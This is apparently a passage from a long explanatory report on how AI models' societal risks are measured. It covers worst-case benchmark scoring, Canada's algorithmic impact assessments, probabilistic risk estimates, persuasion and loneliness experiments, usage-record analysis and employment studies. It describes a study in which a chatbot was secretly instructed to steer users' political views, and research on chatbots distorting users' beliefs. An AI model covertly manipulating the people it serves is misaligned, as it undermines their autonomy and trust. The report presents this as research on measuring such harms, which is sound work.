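Someone who cares most about child safety has a reason to prefer the first weighting, but neither is the correct one. The project still has to choose a weighting for its public label, which grades each model from A to F, partly to put pressure on firms. The large differences between models depend less on this choice. DeepSeek V4 Flash comes last under either weighting, more than 35 points behind the leader.

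### Average and worst-case results

An average can also hide a model's occasional bad answers. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues examined this in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) with the Systemic Risk Index, which they built that September. The index covers the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prioritizes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. It tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

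A model may have seen public test items in training and learned to refuse requests with that exact wording. Emmerson and colleagues therefore exclude the original wording from scoring. They rephrase each request, change its tone, reframe it or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also embed the request in an invented workplace with documents and a job for the AI to do. They calculate an average score across all these versions and a worst-case score that uses only the model's lowest result on each item.

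Worst-case scores are between 14.8 and 36.6 points lower than average scores. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average, at about 72 out of 100, but in the worst case Gemma scores 50 and Llama 36.

Some of the fall comes from requiring a safe answer to every version of a request, and would occur even if the model had no weakness to a particular wording. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to any version of a request 10% of the time, purely by chance, and each request has five versions. On average, 90% of its answers are safe, but it answers all five versions safely for only 59% of requests (0.9 to the fifth power), a fall of 31 percentage points.

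Whether the worst-case or the average score is more useful depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon can rephrase the request until the model complies, so the worst case matters more. A gradual shift in public opinion would come from the answers that millions of people ordinarily receive, and one bad answer in a thousand would hardly affect it. An average is more useful for that kind of harm, but only if it covers ordinary questions, which this index doesn't.

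The evidence is also weakest for manipulation, the category closest to elections and public information. A human rater found that 83% of the sampled rewrites preserved the harm in the original request, but only 67% of the manipulation rewrites did. Changing the tone of a request to mislead voters may turn it into a different request.

The index includes another choice that users can make for themselves, which is how much to count a model's capability against it. If s is the safety score and c the capability score, both out of 100, the combined score is

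score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Take a cautious, very capable model with s = 90 and c = 60, and a less cautious, weaker one with s = 70 and c = 20. At w = 0 only behaviour counts, and the capable model leads by 90 to 70. At w = 0.5 it scores 60 and the weaker model about 75. Both rankings are defensible, because a capable model could do more damage on the occasions when it does misbehave.

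### What a simulated conversation cannot show about society

Even a perfect score on these tests would be little evidence of how a model affects elections or the labour market. ImpactBench has a "social" domain, but it covers a user's own relationships, legal rights and culture. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues list democratic participation and political information among the subjects that future metrics should cover. For now, the benchmark mostly tests for behaviour that could harm individuals.

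The failure rates also don't predict how often models will fail in ordinary use. The simulated users push for a bad answer and most real users don't, so 53.1% is not an estimate of the share of ordinary conversations that go well. The tests also didn't measure later effects on users. A chatbot that writes a student's essay may weaken her reasoning, or it may save her an hour on a course she already understands. Trials with human participants can help to settle which it does, unlike six exchanges with a simulated student.

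A judge who reads conversations one at a time will also miss some effects. Suppose two models each tell every undecided school-leaver what to study, instead of helping them choose. One model spreads its advice over fifty subjects, and the other recommends computer science to half of those who ask. Both fail the same metric equally often, but only the second could leave one profession with too many graduates and others with too few. A developer could detect this difference before release by comparing answers across thousands of conversations, much as Bommasani and colleagues compared several systems by which people they fail. This would add little to the cost of tests that already produce the transcripts.

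Comparing transcripts still wouldn't show how institutions respond. Universities might limit places in computer science, or employers might hire the extra graduates. Simulated conversations include neither, so assessors need another method to account for these responses.

### Impact assessment step by step

An impact assessment starts with the people a system may affect and works back to the system. Governments have long required such studies before anyone builds a dam or motorway. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Reisman and colleagues modelled their 2018 proposal for algorithmic impact assessments on environmental assessment.

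Canada was early to make algorithmic impact assessments compulsory. Its rules on automated decisions took effect in April 2019, and *SCITUS* (2026), a study of Canadian AI rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for systems already in use. The rules bind federal institutions, which are usually deployers, when software makes or supports an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is currently a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

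A department might, for example, want software to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. At the start of the design phase, officials set the scope of the assessment by answering a questionnaire about the decision, their reasons for automating it and what the software will do. They complete it again before launch, because the finished system may differ from the plan.

Next they identify the people affected, including any who face particular barriers. The software might, for example, flag honest claimants because their earnings are irregular. The officials then have to work out how a wrong output could cause harm. A false alarm could delay a payment, which could lead to someone losing her home. The questionnaire covers effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, among others.

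Severity depends partly on how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can undo it. An official can correct a late payment in a day but can't easily reverse an eviction. The department also records whom it consulted, when, and what concerns they raised. Claimants may know about problems that officials haven't thought of, such as a form with no box for seasonal work.

Mitigation comes next, and might include better data, a record of each decision and a way to appeal. The last step is review by someone outside the project, repeated whenever the system changes. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at the second of four impact levels or higher need a peer review, and the department has to publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. Reviewers may come from universities, civil society, other public bodies or private firms.

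### How the Canadian score works

The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw score of at most 169. A score of up to 25% of that maximum is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. Measures to reduce risk earn up to 77 points on a separate scale. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score.

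This deduction can move software to a lower level. Suppose that the benefits software has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the software moves down to Level II. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human has to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A department with good answers about data quality and appeals could therefore avoid this requirement.

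Adding up points can also understate the risk of a system with severe effects. The questions about impact are worth at most 52 points, and the question about the type of decision is worth 8. A system with the worst answer to all of these, but no points for its data, algorithm or project, would score 60, or 36%, and count as a moderate risk. Real systems with severe effects will usually get points elsewhere too, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

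The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. Officials who don't know the answer to a question have to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, where an unknown safeguard gets no credit, but incautious for questions about risk, where an effect that nobody has studied counts as small. Officials are least likely to have studied effects on society. Scoring unknown risks at the middle of the scale or higher would be a simple remedy, and it would also give departments a reason to study them.

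### What happened when Canada used it

Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, written when the rules were new, cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The government has revised the rules several times since. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* listed peer review and the timing of publication among the problems to solve. Amendments in 2023 then required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launching a system.

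Publishing the assessments has been of some use. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published an account of an immigration lawyer who reads them to understand how software affects his clients' cases. Without them, he would have had to guess, or request the documents and wait.

Applicants seem to get less out of the documents. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the official assessment and peer review of a system that sorts visa applications with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasise safeguards and limited effects. The applicants couldn't tell how the system reached its results, so they compared cases and worked out their own theories. Many of their troubles came from waiting and not knowing, which the assessment hardly captured even though a delay can separate a family or make someone lose a job. The study shows that officials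 can complete the form and still miss a type of harm. It doesn't show how common these troubles are, because people who post on Reddit are probably more frustrated than the average applicant.

The same blind spot could affect systems that receive much less scrutiny. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* rate software that helps manage the employment insurance workload at 30 points and Level I, with no peer review required. The software reorders work so that active claims come first. That may well be harmless, but it also changes who waits.

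Canada released a public register of its government's AI systems in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems in it, 86% of them used for the government's internal work. They found that the entries describe the technology but include little about the discretion, training and uncertainty involved in using it. Assessing each system separately would also miss any errors shared by different departments' software.

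Limited evidence from elsewhere is mildly encouraging about cost. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes light assessments of thirteen AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2026. The assessments were cheap and pointed to early problems that were practical to fix. The people involved showed goodwill, but nothing rewarded them for it. It is less clear whether such assessments prevent harm. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, conclude that most methods for evaluating AI systems lack evidence that they are usable or effective. The early evidence for their own alternative comes from a trial on two systems and interviews with six experts.

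Impact assessments are also harder to scope for a general-purpose model. A Canadian department knows which decision it wants to automate and whom that decision affects, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everyone the model will affect. The developer could still assess the most predictable uses and give the results to deployers. Neither of them can learn from a questionnaire how probable a harm is.

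### Estimating the probability of a harm

Engineers estimate the chance of rare disasters with probabilistic risk assessment. The method became prominent in the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and the chemical industry. It breaks a disaster into a sequence of events and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before. Suppose a reactor's main pump fails once in 100 years, the backup then fails one time in 50, and the operators then react too late one time in 10. The reactor would overheat about once in 50,000 years (100 × 50 × 10). Engineers can estimate this without ever having seen the reactor overheat, because they have records of how often pumps fail.

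*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method is harder to apply to AI. Assessors can't break a language model down into components with known failure rates. Its behaviour also changes as developers update it and users find new purposes for it, and the worst outcomes have no history from which to calculate a frequency. Harm to society is harder still to assess because it depends on how people and institutions adapt.

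Their version of the method therefore uses broad bands for likelihood and severity, where one band might be ten times as high as the next. Assessors first ask what harm the model's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use could each make possible. They trace pathways forwards from the model to society and backwards from a harm to its possible causes. For each pathway, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

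The uses and limits of such an estimate can be seen in an example where the harm is that a covert persuasion campaign, run with a new chatbot model, changes the winner of a particular national election. Four things have to happen for this harm to occur. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step, given that the previous steps have happened | Low estimate | High estimate | High divided by low |
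|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the model for a large covert campaign | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Neither the developer nor online platforms stop it in time | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| It moves at least half a percentage point of voters from one candidate to the other | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| The election is so close that this changes the winner | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| **All four steps** | **0.0004%** | **0.6%** | **1,500** |

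The low estimates multiply to 4 in a million, and the high ones to 6 in a thousand. None of the ranges looks absurd on its own, but the results differ by a factor of 1,500. On a scale where each band covers a factor of ten, the answer could fall into any of four bands. If the model were available during fifty such elections and their results were independent, the chance that a campaign changed at least one of them would be between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 4, and a government would be unlikely to treat those two risks the same way.

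This calculation assumes that the estimates are all too high or all too low, so it overstates the uncertainty if the errors are unrelated and partly cancel out. In that case, if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range runs from about 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a factor of roughly 50. But an assessor who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about the others, and then the wider range is more accurate.

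The table also shows where research would help most. The third step contributes a factor of 20, more than any other. If experiments on persuasion could narrow that step's estimate to between 5% and 10%, the overall factor would fall from 1,500 to 150. Better statistics on close elections could reduce the 1,500 by a factor of 5 at most. A developer with money for one study should therefore spend it on persuasion, and this holds even for people who doubt the final percentages.

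The calculation misses two kinds of harm. The first is any harm whose pathway the assessor didn't think of, because a pathway missing from the table is treated as impossible. For example, the same election could change without any campaign if many voters ask the chatbot for honest advice and it leans slightly towards one party. The second is gradual change. Trust in the news can decline by any amount, whereas a reactor either overheats or doesn't. To estimate the probability of such a decline, an assessor has to pick a threshold, such as a fall of ten percentage points in five years, and then separate the model's effect from everything else that affects trust.

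### False precision and unstated guesses

Critics say that figures such as "a risk of 0.015%" make guesses look like measurements. Readers may remember the figure and forget the range, especially when a report card condenses dozens of estimates into a grade. There is a little evidence for this worry. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the Systemic Risk Index, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The group was small, and its members rated their own understanding. Estimates based on judgement are easier to misread than the index's scores, which came from tests.

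Wisakanto and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because developers already act on assumptions about which risks are serious and often leave them undocumented. A company that releases a model without estimating its effect on elections has still decided that the risk is acceptable. Nobody outside the company can challenge that decision, because there is no figure or argument to dispute. In the example, a political scientist could object that 20% is far too high for the third step and cite studies of campaigns. She couldn't dispute a statement that the developer "takes election integrity seriously" in the same way.

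The reply is a good argument for writing estimates down, but it doesn't justify every use of them. Whether an estimate can settle a decision depends on where its range lies. Suppose a regulator would tolerate a risk of 1 in 10,000 per election. The example's range extends far above and below that limit, so the estimate can't show that the model is safe enough, and giving only the midpoint of about 1.5 in 10,000 would hide this. If the whole range lay below 1 in a million, the same rough method would be good enough, because even a tenfold error in the upper estimate would leave the risk well under the limit.

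A developer that wants to release its model could also use a written estimate to mislead deliberately, by choosing the low figure at each of the four steps and reporting 4 in a million, without saying anything clearly false. Publishing both ends of each range, with reasons, makes this harder. It is harder still if someone with no stake in the release fills in the same table separately, because a large difference between the two versions would show which step needs evidence.

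## Experiments with people and data from real use

Evidence about a model's effects on society has to come from real people, because simulated users cannot lose a job or change how they vote. Researchers run experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of an AI system, analyse records of how people use AI in ordinary life, and look for changes in statistics about whole populations. Experiments are best at establishing cause, but they usually involve a few thousand volunteers and end within months. Usage records can cover millions of people, but they don't show what happens after a conversation ends. Population statistics include everyone, but the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of other events in the same years.

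### Persuasion in a single conversation

AI models can now change people's minds better than expert human persuaders can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

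The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. Compared with the control group, the debaters moved participants by 8.3 points, the canvassers by 6.9 and the AI models by about 13. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to collect for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

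The AI models seem to have won by writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. This is worrying for public information because it suggests that audiences won't penalise a persuasive model for being wrong.

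Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the policy experiments for their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

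### Persuasion over eight weeks

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in a political discussion, which few chatbot users have any reason to do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people talk about whatever they like. They built a chatbot service resembling ChatGPT and recruited voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The voters had four weeks to get used to it, and then the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups.

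For the covert group, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction for the same eight weeks. Users in one of these two groups then each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view at length.

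When people's answers are treated as votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert argument shifted support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combines three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), so the open conversation was about ten times as effective by that measure.

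Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the arguments reached, so exposure accounts for a factor of two and leaves a factor of about five unexplained.

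Weaker messages and the fading of their effect over time probably explain much of the rest. The median length of the text about basic income was 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. People answered the final questions right after the open conversation, but they might have received a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people whose last opening for the subject came within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of actually receiving the argument was 0.14. That is still well below 0.36, but the comparison is rough because people's own behaviour determined who was in this subgroup.

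An assessor who had only the single-session result would greatly overestimate the risk. Suppose that half of a country's voters use a chatbot that secretly favours one side in a referendum. Multiplying 21 points by one half gives a predicted national shift of more than 10 points, enough to overturn most results. The eight-week figure, from the same experiment and for the same policy, gives half a point. The single session measures the effect of one persuasive conversation, but a forecast for society also depends on how often such conversations happen and how long the effect lasts.

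Half a point can still decide a close vote, and the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or several times larger. Velez and colleagues think a more polarising issue would produce smaller shifts than basic income did. But their instruction was deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it. A more forceful campaign would be easier to notice. Even with the restrained instruction, the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it.

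Simon (2026) draws a more reassuring conclusion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, arguing that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and sees no evidence of such influence outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt shifts of 10 or 20 points, which pollsters would notice, but almost no reason to doubt a shift of half a point, which only an enormous trial could reliably detect.

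### Chatbots and loneliness

Experiments on how chatbots affect loneliness have to last longer than one conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages, about eleven per person per day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use before and after the four weeks.

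The random assignments had small and mixed effects. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal topics slightly increased loneliness and tended to reduce dependence. Most consistently, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people.

That last result doesn't establish that heavier use made people lonelier, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. As with social media, people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial also had no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot.

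*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) added that comparison, but it tested a different product, so it does not replicate the earlier trial. For three weeks, 183 people spent ten minutes a day either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Talking to the chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater influence on their relationships with family and friends.

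But a trial with about 90 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The hypothetical chatbot makes each user one point lonelier on a hundred-point scale. If people's scores typically differ from the average by about 20 points, that effect is only 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial would need roughly 6,300 people per group to have the same chance of detecting it. Neither study was nearly that large, so we still don't know whether chatbots make a very large number of people slightly lonelier.

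### How a developer can study millions of conversations

Developers can observe far more people than any trial could include, but users' conversations with chatbots are private. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a method for summarising them in stages. Suppose a user has lost her job and asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for help with a cover letter.

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes a short description, such as "wants help with a job application after redundancy", with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
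2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
3. A language model writes a title and a summary for each group.
4. The system discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, because a summary of a few people could identify one of them.
5. A language model grades the privacy of each remaining summary from 1 to 5, to catch any personal details that got through.

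Staff then work with the summaries and the size of each group, without reading the cover letter. The safeguards can fail. *Clio* acknowledges that personal details might survive several stages if they all make the same mistake, and that even an anonymous summary could expose something sensitive about a community. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack designed to extract private information from such summaries.

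The same approach can answer questions chosen in advance. For the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess anonymised transcripts for the complexity of the task, the user's purpose, how much Claude decided for itself and whether it succeeded. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) added continuous sampling; earlier editions had used data from a single week. It reports that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. About 93% of conversations produced something the user could take away, most often an explanation (17%) or a document (15%). Just before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

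Records this detailed can help an assessor judge how far a laboratory result applies. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations from the last full week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Velez and colleagues report that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, included a request for a voting recommendation. A chatbot that gave biased voting advice would therefore have had few chances to do so, at least among these users.

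Anthropic has also looked for harm directly. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more highly than others, so a company that relied on satisfaction scores could miss the problem or make it worse.

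Privacy protections make rare harms harder to find. With a minimum group size of 50, the system would drop 25 requests for voting advice unless someone had thought beforehand to ask about voting. A larger sample brings uncommon harms above the minimum, but not a harm that affects only a dozen people.

### What usage records leave out

Claude's users differ from the general population. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying them and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their usage. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% of the linked respondents were women. Survey respondents may differ from other users, but computer and mathematical work makes up a similar share of Claude's usage. Adding up several companies' figures wouldn't accurately describe the population either, because many people use more than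 one chatbot and others use none.

Transcripts also don't show what happened after the conversation. Anthropic ran a survey to try to fill this gap, but self-reports have limits. Respondents who hand whole tasks to Claude reported learning as much from using AI as other respondents did, though Anthropic concedes that they may have lost skills without noticing. Only 10% of respondents thought it likely that they would lose their own jobs within a year, yet over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. Checking these expectations requires payroll records.

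Outsiders also have to take the published figures largely on trust, because they can't see the conversations to reclassify them. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) began to open up some access by launching the Economic Research Exchange, in which outside researchers work on projects with the company. Because the company selects the researchers, the programme is less useful for studying questions it would prefer to avoid.

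### Young workers and AI

Of AI's effects on society, employment has the richest population statistics. Most studies start from an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do. People or a language model judge which of the occupation's tasks AI could help with. If those tasks take up 70% of a bookkeeper's time, the exposure score for bookkeeping is 70%. The score describes what is technically possible and doesn't measure whether any employer uses AI for those tasks.

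*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) combined such scores with monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees from the payroll company ADP, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore have about 19% fewer young workers than they would if employment there had grown as fast as in the rest (1 − 89/110). Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline among young workers comes mostly from reduced hiring, not dismissals. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies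 that use Claude also described few layoffs but less hiring.

The 19% is a gap between young people's employment in exposed occupations and in others, not a count of lost jobs. Suppose that each group has 1,000 young workers, and that 50 people who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The groups then have 950 and 1,050 workers, a gap of nearly 10%, although everyone has a job. Some of the 19% may come from this kind of switching, or from growth in unexposed occupations that has nothing to do with AI.

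Usage records strengthen the case that AI is involved. Using the Economic Index, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and was flat or rising in those where people mostly work with it. There is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would produce this pattern, though they might hurt software firms more than hospitals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

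### Why studies of employment disagree

Part of the disagreement is about timing. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points out that the US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Two of the papers it covers found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those two events. Remote work is another possible cause, because it makes inexperienced staff harder to train. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such factors, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. AI was better and more widely used by then, so an effect from AI is more plausible than in 2022.

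The choice of controls is disputable. The gap shrinks when researchers compare only occupations with similar levels of education. That might mean the market for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, it would affect graduates most, and controlling for education would hide a real effect.

Brookings, an American think tank, warns that results also depend on how exposure is measured. They depend on the choice of firms too. ADP's sample contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Other studies compare firms or workers that adopt AI with those that don't. SIEPR describes Danish research in which adoption changed people's tasks but not their employment, hours or pay. It also describes a study in which American firms that bought AI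 tools grew by 10% over the next two years. Growing firms may be more willing to buy new tools, so the American result doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

Experiments can't settle the matter either, because they measure productivity while staffing stays the same. In a call-centre study that SIEPR reviews, an AI assistant helped novices resolve 30% more problems per hour but did not help the most skilled agents. If customers have the same number of problems, the centre needs 23% fewer novice hours to solve them (1 − 1/1.3). Whether people lose work depends on how much demand grows when a service gets cheaper.

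### OpenAI's jobs study

OpenAI's own study, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), treats demand as central. It sorts 921 occupations, which cover nearly all American jobs, by how much of the work AI could do, whether the job needs a human for physical, legal or personal reasons, and how strongly demand responds to price.

The amount by which customers buy more when prices fall can reverse the result. Suppose that AI cuts the labour in a service by 10% and the price falls by 10%. If customers then buy 8% more, the work needed is 0.9 × 1.08, or about 97% of what it was, so jobs are lost. If they buy 15% more, the work needed rises to 0.9 × 1.15, or about 104%, so jobs are added. Richmond had no measured response for most occupations and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models to estimate it, so a language model's guess can determine whether an occupation is put in the shrinking or the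 growing group. Richmond calls the values rough approximations and describes the groups as a map of where pressure may emerge, not a forecast.

| Group | Share of jobs | Work that AI could do | Work for which people already use ChatGPT | Change in unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganise, perhaps with fewer workers | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 points |
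| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 points |

Richmond tests the framework against records of ChatGPT use and finds about three times as much use in the high-risk group as in the group with less immediate change. This is weaker support than it seems, because AI can do far more of the work in high-risk jobs. Actual use as a share of possible use is 26% for the high-risk group, 23% for the group with less immediate change, and highest, at 31%, for the jobs that could grow.

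Unemployment rose most in the group where it should have changed least, which Richmond takes as a sign that AI's effect on the labour market is still hard to identify. The measure is also poorly suited to the question, because Richmond assigns unemployed people to their most recent occupation. A graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer may have no previous occupation, or may be counted among unemployed café staff because she last worked in a café. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, this method could miss the effect or record it in the wrong group.

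### Combining the evidence

A claim about society becomes much stronger when researchers can combine an experiment with usage records to predict a change, then check that prediction against population statistics. Suppose the claim is that companion chatbots are making a country lonelier (all the figures here are invented). A large trial finds that using one for an hour a day for six months makes people 2 points lonelier on the hundred-point scale. Usage records from all the main companies show that 5% of all adults and 30% of those aged 18 to 24 use such chatbots that much. Researchers would then predict that average loneliness rises by 0.1 points among all adults and 0.6 points among the younger group.

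A survey would have to question about 630,000 adults each time to detect a 0.1-point rise in loneliness, but only about 17,500 young people to detect a 0.6-point rise among them. Researchers should therefore focus on young people, and say so before they see the results. If loneliness among the young rose by 3 points and the prediction is right, chatbots would account for about a fifth of the increase, so a headline that blamed them for all of it would be wrong.

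The prediction leaves out any effect on people who don't use chatbots, such as a friend whom a user no longer calls. To measure that effect, researchers could introduce an app to whole colleges at randomly chosen times and survey every student, including those who never install it. That would cost more, because students at the same college resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated people.

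Other claims lack different kinds of evidence. For covert political persuasion, an experiment and some usage figures already exist, but the predicted shift of half a point is too small to detect in an election result. An assessor could audit a chatbot's answers to show that it favoured one side, and could show that it might have changed the outcome, but nobody could show that it did. For the claim about young workers, the population statistics are the strongest evidence and a causal test is missing. Comparing firms that chose to adopt AI with firms that didn't is not enough, for the reasons that apply to the growing firms. A large employer could provide a better test by introducing AI to its offices in random order and recording how many beginners each one hired.

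In that case, the employer would have the hiring records, the AI developer would have the usage records, and a payroll company or statistical agency would know whether the rejected beginners found work elsewhere. Anthropic's survey shows that a developer can link people's chatbot use to information from other sources without staff reading the conversations. A public agency would need the developer's cooperation to do the same.

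## What developers report, and why they assess too little unprompted

Developers can investigate some of their models' effects without help from an employer or a public agency. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a model card or system card, which describes the model and gives test results. The coverage of harm in these documents is a rough guide to how much developers look for it when nobody makes them.

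### What developers publish with a new model

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected the documents that came with 186 model releases, along with 248 sources published after a release. Outsiders wrote 211 of the later sources and developers wrote 17. In the other 20, a developer tested its own models alongside competitors'.

The team looked for the seven kinds of effect that Solaiman and colleagues assign to a base system, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and scored each from 0 to 3. The score was 0 for no information, 1 for a vague remark (such as that the company checks for bias), 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a concrete result with enough detail about the method for a reader to understand it. On average, developers scored 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

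| Subject | Release documents with nothing on it | Third-party evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Labour of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

The last column counts an evaluation once for every model it covers.

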